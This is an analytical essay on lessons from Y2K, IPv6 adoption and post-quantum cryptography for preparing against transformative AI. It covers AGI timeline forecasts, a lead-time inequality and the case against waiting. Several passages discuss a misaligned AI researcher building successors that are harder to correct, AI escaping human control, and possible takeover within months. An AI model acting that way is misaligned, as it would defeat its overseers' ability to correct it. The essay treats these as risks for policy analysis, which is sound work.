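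A simple example shows what address sharing did to those choices. Suppose two networks can each adopt IPv6 at a cost of 3, and each gains 5 if both adopt it but nothing if only one does. Sharing addresses is worth 3 to a network that waits, but it causes the other network 2 of trouble. The numbers are only an illustration, and the table gives the result for one of the two networks:

| | The other adopts | The other waits |
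|---|---|---|
| No sharing: adopt | 2 | −3 |
| No sharing: wait | 0 | 0 |
| With sharing: adopt | 2 | −5 |
| With sharing: wait | 3 | 1 |

Without address sharing, each network does best by doing the same as the other. Setting a date for adopting IPv6 might then be enough to get both to switch, provided that each believes the other will keep to it. With sharing, each network does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore wait and get a payoff of 1, although each would have got 2 if both had adopted IPv6.

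Better forecasts do not help in that situation, because neither network has made a mistake. Somebody has to change the payoffs. If a fine, for example, reduced the payoff from waiting by 2, a network that expected the other to adopt would get 2 by adopting and only 1 by waiting. It would still do worse by adopting if the other waited, so the networks would need both the fine and an adoption date they trusted.

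Procrastination and this collective problem therefore need different remedies. People who know they procrastinate may welcome a binding deadline even if nobody else has one, but either network operator in the example would refuse a deadline that did not also bind the other.

Y2K had less of this problem, because a company that repaired its payroll program benefited whether or not its competitors did the same. But the problem still arose to some extent, because countries that started late relied on work that others had paid for.

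### What four cases cannot separate

Y2K had a fixed date, a known repair, harm that fell on the owners of faulty systems, and close public measurement. Because these were all present together, nobody can tell from the result how much each contributed. The causes of delay in IPv4 are also hard to separate. Networks had a good workaround in address sharing, nobody had the power to make them change, and those who waited suffered little. Without address sharing, scarcity might have forced networks to move to IPv6 without any enforcement, or they might have found another way to wait.

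The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of the deadline, because the press paid more attention to Y2K as 2000 approached. The effects of enforcement and measurement are also hard to separate, because the officials who collected progress reports from agencies had influence over the agencies' budgets.

Another possible explanation is that action comes faster when fewer parties have to decide. A few companies could add post-quantum key agreement to most browsers and many websites, and one mobile operator changed the course of IPv6 in India. This might account for the fast cases without any of the seven explanations. It does not explain Y2K, in which a huge number of organisations acted, though most of them could benefit from repairing their own systems without waiting for others.

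Comparisons within a case are more informative because more of the background stays the same. Key agreement and certificates face the same Q-Day, yet key agreement changed much sooner. The date therefore can't explain the difference, but the size of the new signatures, the number of parties involved and the need to stop accepting old signatures still could.

The next few years may provide a better test of how enforcement affects preparation. The US government plans to require certain contractors to use post-quantum methods by the end of 2030, while private owners of critical infrastructure have no federal deadline. Researchers could compare companies from the two groups that are similar in size and equipment. They would need to start recording progress before the deadline begins to affect it, and to account for suppliers that sell the same new products to both groups.

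## Which lessons apply to transformative AI

Y2K had a known deadline, but forecasts of when AI will match skilled professionals at nearly all mental work differ by more than twenty years. People preparing for transformative AI therefore have to decide which forecasts to plan for.

### When forecasters expect it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. A system counted as AGI only if it was commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperformed the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

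The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent, to account for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, gives roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

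This definition concerns what AI can do, whereas transformative AI means a change in the economy and society. On a survey question closer to that meaning, experts on average gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would match or exceed that of agriculture. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but some experts evidently think AI could transform society before it meets the survey's definition of AGI.

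The AI Futures Project, the group that modelled Anthropic's training delay, expects much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. That milestone is about as demanding as the survey's definition of AGI, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap of more than 20 years between the two forecasts. The predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

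Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculate that if progress merely continues at the recent pace, the superhuman researcher will arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Cotra had already noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

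The group's dates can change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved the median date for automating coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change and slightly more confidence. Yet even the most aggressive forecast at that time assigned less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied three months later.

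Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only AI research, so its report doesn't show how soon AI could do every other kind of work. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But they were comparing the newest AI with an older model, so the full effect of AI must be larger.

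There is also a gap between test scores and daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than what OpenAI measured inside the company and 41 times longer than what Google measured.

However, most forecasters have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. In the 2026 survey, for example, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

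The experts' 2050 median is therefore probably too late, especially since they answered before METR published its report. The objections to the 2027 forecast are also strong, particularly the one about work outside AI research. A sensible plan has to allow for both.

### How much time slow adoption leaves

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades even if AI itself improves quickly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods. Developers have to learn slowly from experience when mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to make each stage safe enough before expanding to the next.

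People also take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures suggest that a technology can be widely available but little used. They are weaker evidence that adoption will stay slow, because they are over two years old and describe much less capable systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI will stop improving. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) says their view holds unless there is a sharp break, for example because AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts such a break within two to ten years, and says the resulting systems would overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

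Slow adoption leaves more time for some safeguards than for others. A government planning for lost jobs could have many years, because employers have to reorganise their work first. A developer needs to have protection against theft ready by the time a dangerous model exists, because the model could be stolen before any hospital or factory adopts it. AI research may also be one of the easiest kinds of work to change, because the people who build the tools also use them. Deadlines also differed in post-quantum cryptography, where secrets needed protection years before signatures did.

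### Mosca's inequality with an uncertain arrival

Mosca's inequality can be adapted to compare the lead time of AI safeguards with these forecasts. Let *y* be the number of years needed to develop and deploy the safeguards, and *z* the number of years until AI reaches the level they are meant for. In the original, *x* was how long data had to stay secret. Here it is the number of years the safeguards must be in use before AI reaches that level, so that people can find their faults. The safeguards are late if *x* + *y* > *z*.

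Suppose, purely for illustration, that *y* is 10 and *x* is 2, so the work must start 12 years ahead. The table uses the experts' forecasts and adds a smaller job that needs only 4 years:

| Year | Chance of AGI by then | Last start for the 12-year job | Last start for the 4-year job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 2027 | 2035 |
| 2050 | 40% | 2038 | 2046 |
| 2065 | 60% | 2053 | 2061 |

If the median arrival date is 2050, a planner who starts the 12-year job in 2038 has an even chance of finishing too late. Keeping that chance to one in five requires starting in 2027. A late median therefore justifies waiting only if the planner accepts a substantial risk of being unprepared when AI arrives.

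The same figures can be used to roughly estimate the cost of delay. Between 2039 and 2050, the chance of arrival rises by 20 percentage points, or about 1.8 points a year. Each year of delay in starting the 12-year job after 2027 therefore adds about 1.8 points to the chance of being late. If the safeguards would prevent $1 trillion of damage, each year of delay costs about $18 billion on average. Waiting could still be right if another year of research saved more than that, for example by showing that a planned safeguard would not work.

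The early forecast affects which work to choose more than when to start. Suppose a planner thinks the AI Futures Project has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and takes 50 percent as the middle of its range for white-collar work. That implies at least a 5 percent chance of arrival before 2028. Neither job in the table could be finished by then, so unless developers slowed down, only measures that take a few months would help.

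That possibility is one place where the adaptation fails, because AI developers can change *z* themselves, whereas the owner of a database cannot postpone Q-Day. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would leave just enough time for a 12-year job started in 2028. But developers might also use the safeguards as a reason to go faster, which would shorten *z*.

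The inequality also assumes that *y* exists. An organisation changing its encryption can install a published standard, but nobody knows whether finding a reliable way to control very capable AI will take five years or fifty, and the research could fail even if it starts early. AI may also shorten both *y* and *z*, so a planner cannot estimate the two separately.

### Two ways to learn from Y2K

The most direct published comparison is *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a specialist in programming tools. It treats Y2K as a rare case in which people saw a technical disaster coming and cooperated to stop it, and contrasts this with the response to COVID-19. The author hopes that preventing AI from escaping human control will turn out more like Y2K.

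The post suggests several reasons why Y2K went better. Specialists did most of the work. The fault did not adapt to the repairs, so a bank that had corrected its programs no longer needed the consultants. Organisations could also set their clocks forward to see what would happen if they did nothing. One reader thought this must have been decisive. Another pointed out that organisations had about three years to fit in a one-time job, whereas governments had about three weeks to respond to COVID-19, with measures they then had to keep up.

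On this list, AI looks more like the pandemic. Specialists can do much of the work, but they have to repeat it for each new model, and the problem changes as models become more capable. The comparison therefore supports the claim that international cooperation on a technical problem is possible, but it gives much less reason to expect such cooperation on AI.

In a 2026 essay, Loeb draws a different lesson, that we should worry less about doomsday and more about dependence. Y2K threatened electricity, banking and telephones because they had all come to rely on computers, often without anyone noticing. In May 1998, President Clinton warned in a directive that critical infrastructure was becoming more automated and connected, which created new weaknesses. AI is now entering banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry, so even people who refuse to use it may come to depend on it.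 Loeb asks which of today's cheap and convenient technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years, as two-digit years did.

Organisations can follow this advice without a forecast. A bank can find out now which of its payments would stop if an AI supplier failed. But Loeb doesn't show that the larger dangers are unlikely, and an inventory of banks and power stations would not reveal a dangerous model inside an AI company. An organisation can work on its dependence on AI without dismissing those dangers.

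### What Y2K had and AI lacks

Programmers knew how to fix the Y2K bug, but AI developers, who can correct particular faults, have no method that they know will keep a much more capable system under control. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to have such a method for a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic's decision to delay training until its alignment and security improved suggests that at least one company sees a problem, though it does not prove that the problem is as hard as Lifland and colleagues think.

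Testing is also harder for transformative AI than it was for Y2K. Chrysler tested a car plant for Y2K by changing the date on its clocks. AI developers can test only the models they have already built, so they can't test the abilities that models will have in 2029. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also warns that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure.

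A model that passes its tests may still fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and doctors who needed the warning had not yet done so. Y2K tests with a false date could also miss faults, but the engineers knew which condition they had to reproduce.

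The incentives also differ. A company that finished its Y2K repairs early did not harm its competitors, and it usually wanted its suppliers to finish early too. An AI company that slows down to work on safety may lose customers, staff and investment to one that doesn't. AI companies are more like the networks that put off IPv6, which benefited from waiting while others bore some of the harm. The comparison is not exact, because an AI company's own staff and investors would also suffer in a catastrophe. But each company may reasonably think that its own restraint would do little to prevent one.

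The most important difference may be whether people can recover from a mistake. Fix on failure worked for many Y2K faults because people could still switch off the system and correct the program. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of many AI failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading. But Lifland and colleagues fear that a company could use a misaligned AI researcher to build that AI's successors, each harder to correct. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

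Nobody has conclusive evidence on whether such a takeover could happen, but the two kinds of failure call for different policies. When people can notice and reverse the harm, waiting for small failures and fixing them is often cheaper than preventing them all. When a single failure could leave nobody able to repair the damage, a good record with small failures is weak evidence that waiting is safe.

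### Waiting for AI to do the safety work

Organisations that started their Y2K repairs late could use much cheaper tools, and AI could make safety research cheaper in the same way. If automated researchers will soon do in a week what takes people a year, much of the work people do by hand today may be a waste of money.

AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which, on such tasks, the AI model Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. AI might therefore be able to try many approaches to a measurable safety problem and keep the ones that work.

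AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This result may not last, because AI models improve quickly.

Open-ended work depends on judgement, and small differences in judgement compound. Suppose a research programme involves five choices between two approaches, and one wrong choice ruins it. A researcher who chooses correctly 80 percent of the time gets all five right 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), while one who chooses correctly 60 percent of the time does so 8 percent of the time.

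Waiting for AI that is much better at research would not necessarily be safe, because companies would also use it to develop more capable AI. Suppose that, at human speed, the remaining safety work takes 12 months and a dangerous model is also 12 months away. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, each takes 3 months, and the safety work still finishes just as the dangerous model arrives.

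If a quarter of the safety work depends on human judgement and cannot go faster, the safety work takes 3 + 9/4 = 5.25 months, and the dangerous model arrives more than two months before it is finished. But a shortage of computing power could hold back capabilities work. If that work only doubled in speed, the dangerous model would be 6 months away, and the safety work would finish about three weeks before it arrived. The case for waiting therefore depends on AI helping safety more than it helps capabilities, or on companies giving safety a larger share of their AI labour.

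Y2K engineers could also check an automatic tool's repairs by running the repaired program with a false date. Someone who asks a misaligned AI to align its successor has no equally simple check, which is why Lifland and colleagues think relying on such an AI would be so dangerous.

Some safety work is probably still worth leaving to AI, especially long searches for better methods against a known fault. But somebody first has to define the fault and decide how to measure it. Work on how to measure faults is worth starting now because it makes later automated research more useful.

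### The charge of crying wolf

Critics say that warnings about AI belong to a long series of false alarms. Mueller (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that after the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war. For Mueller, the latest example is the idea that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade.

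This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, including those by eminent people, but it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. A list of failed warnings leaves out the ones that came true, and no historical record could include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Some of the failed warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted, which is the preparedness paradox.

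A warning can also be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, and the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real. The expected benefit is $2 billion, twice the cost. If governments acted on ten separate warnings like this, they would spend $10 billion to prevent an average of $20 billion of damage, and on average nine of the ten warnings would look like false alarms.

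This reasoning works only if the probabilities are roughly right, and it could justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is large enough. False alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. A forecaster who wants to be believed in 2030 therefore has a reason to state probabilities now and to admit mistakes.

The AI Futures Project has done this better than most. It publishes its probabilities, and in its August update it compared its earlier predictions with events. The group left at least a 35 percent chance that AI will not be able to do all white-collar work by the start of 2028, so that outcome would not refute its forecast. But it said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so a miss should count against its methods. The condition about a deliberate slowdown could make the result hard to judge. It would help if the group stated in advance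 how much slowdown would excuse a miss.

Those who issue warnings also need to revise them when evidence is reassuring, as happened with projections of embedded-chip failures during 1999. Tadepalli complains that people react more strongly to evidence of fast AI progress than to evidence against it. The criticism is fair if they ignore findings such as Naam's, but Todd's comparison suggests that forecasters as a whole have recently tended to do the opposite.

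### Measures that make sense either way

The people who disagree most about when AI will transform the world agree on several policies. In November 2025, forecasters who expect this within a decade published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor (Kapoor et al., 2025). They all support openness from developers, independent audits, government staff able to track AI progress, and limits on letting AI control critical systems by itself. They also oppose letting AI improve itself without monitoring.

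Audits would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2050. Even by 2027, auditors may find a faulty safeguard in time to correct it, and a later arrival would give them decades to improve their methods. However, developers have to give outsiders access to valuable secrets and may have to wait for the results. Governments would also need to hire people whom AI companies pay very well.

Loeb's concern about dependence suggests another measure that does not rely on a date. Operators of essential services could list where they use AI and practise working without it. This would limit the damage from an ordinary software failure as well as from a hostile AI. But a hospital or power company would have to keep enough trained people to take over, and those people would look like an unnecessary expense in every year without a failure. The list would also need regular updates, because suppliers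 keep adding AI to products that customers already own.

Keeping people in control of critical systems can cause deaths where AI is safer than people. Kapoor and colleagues, who want society to be more resilient to AI failures, point out that people have resisted self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. A rule that gave AI more independence as evidence of its reliability accumulated would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to collect the evidence.

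A long pause is much harder to justify under both forecasts. If a superhuman AI researcher is a year away and nobody can control it, a pause could be worth almost any economic loss. If AI's effects take decades, a pause would delay medical and economic benefits to prevent a distant danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures could make things worse in that case, by adding to the inequality that new technologies often bring.

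Governments could prepare for a pause without starting one, by agreeing on how inspectors would count the computers used for AI research and what evidence would trigger a slowdown. These agreements would take years to negotiate. They would also give governments a power they could misuse, for instance to protect a favoured company, so legislators would have to decide who could use it and when it would expire.
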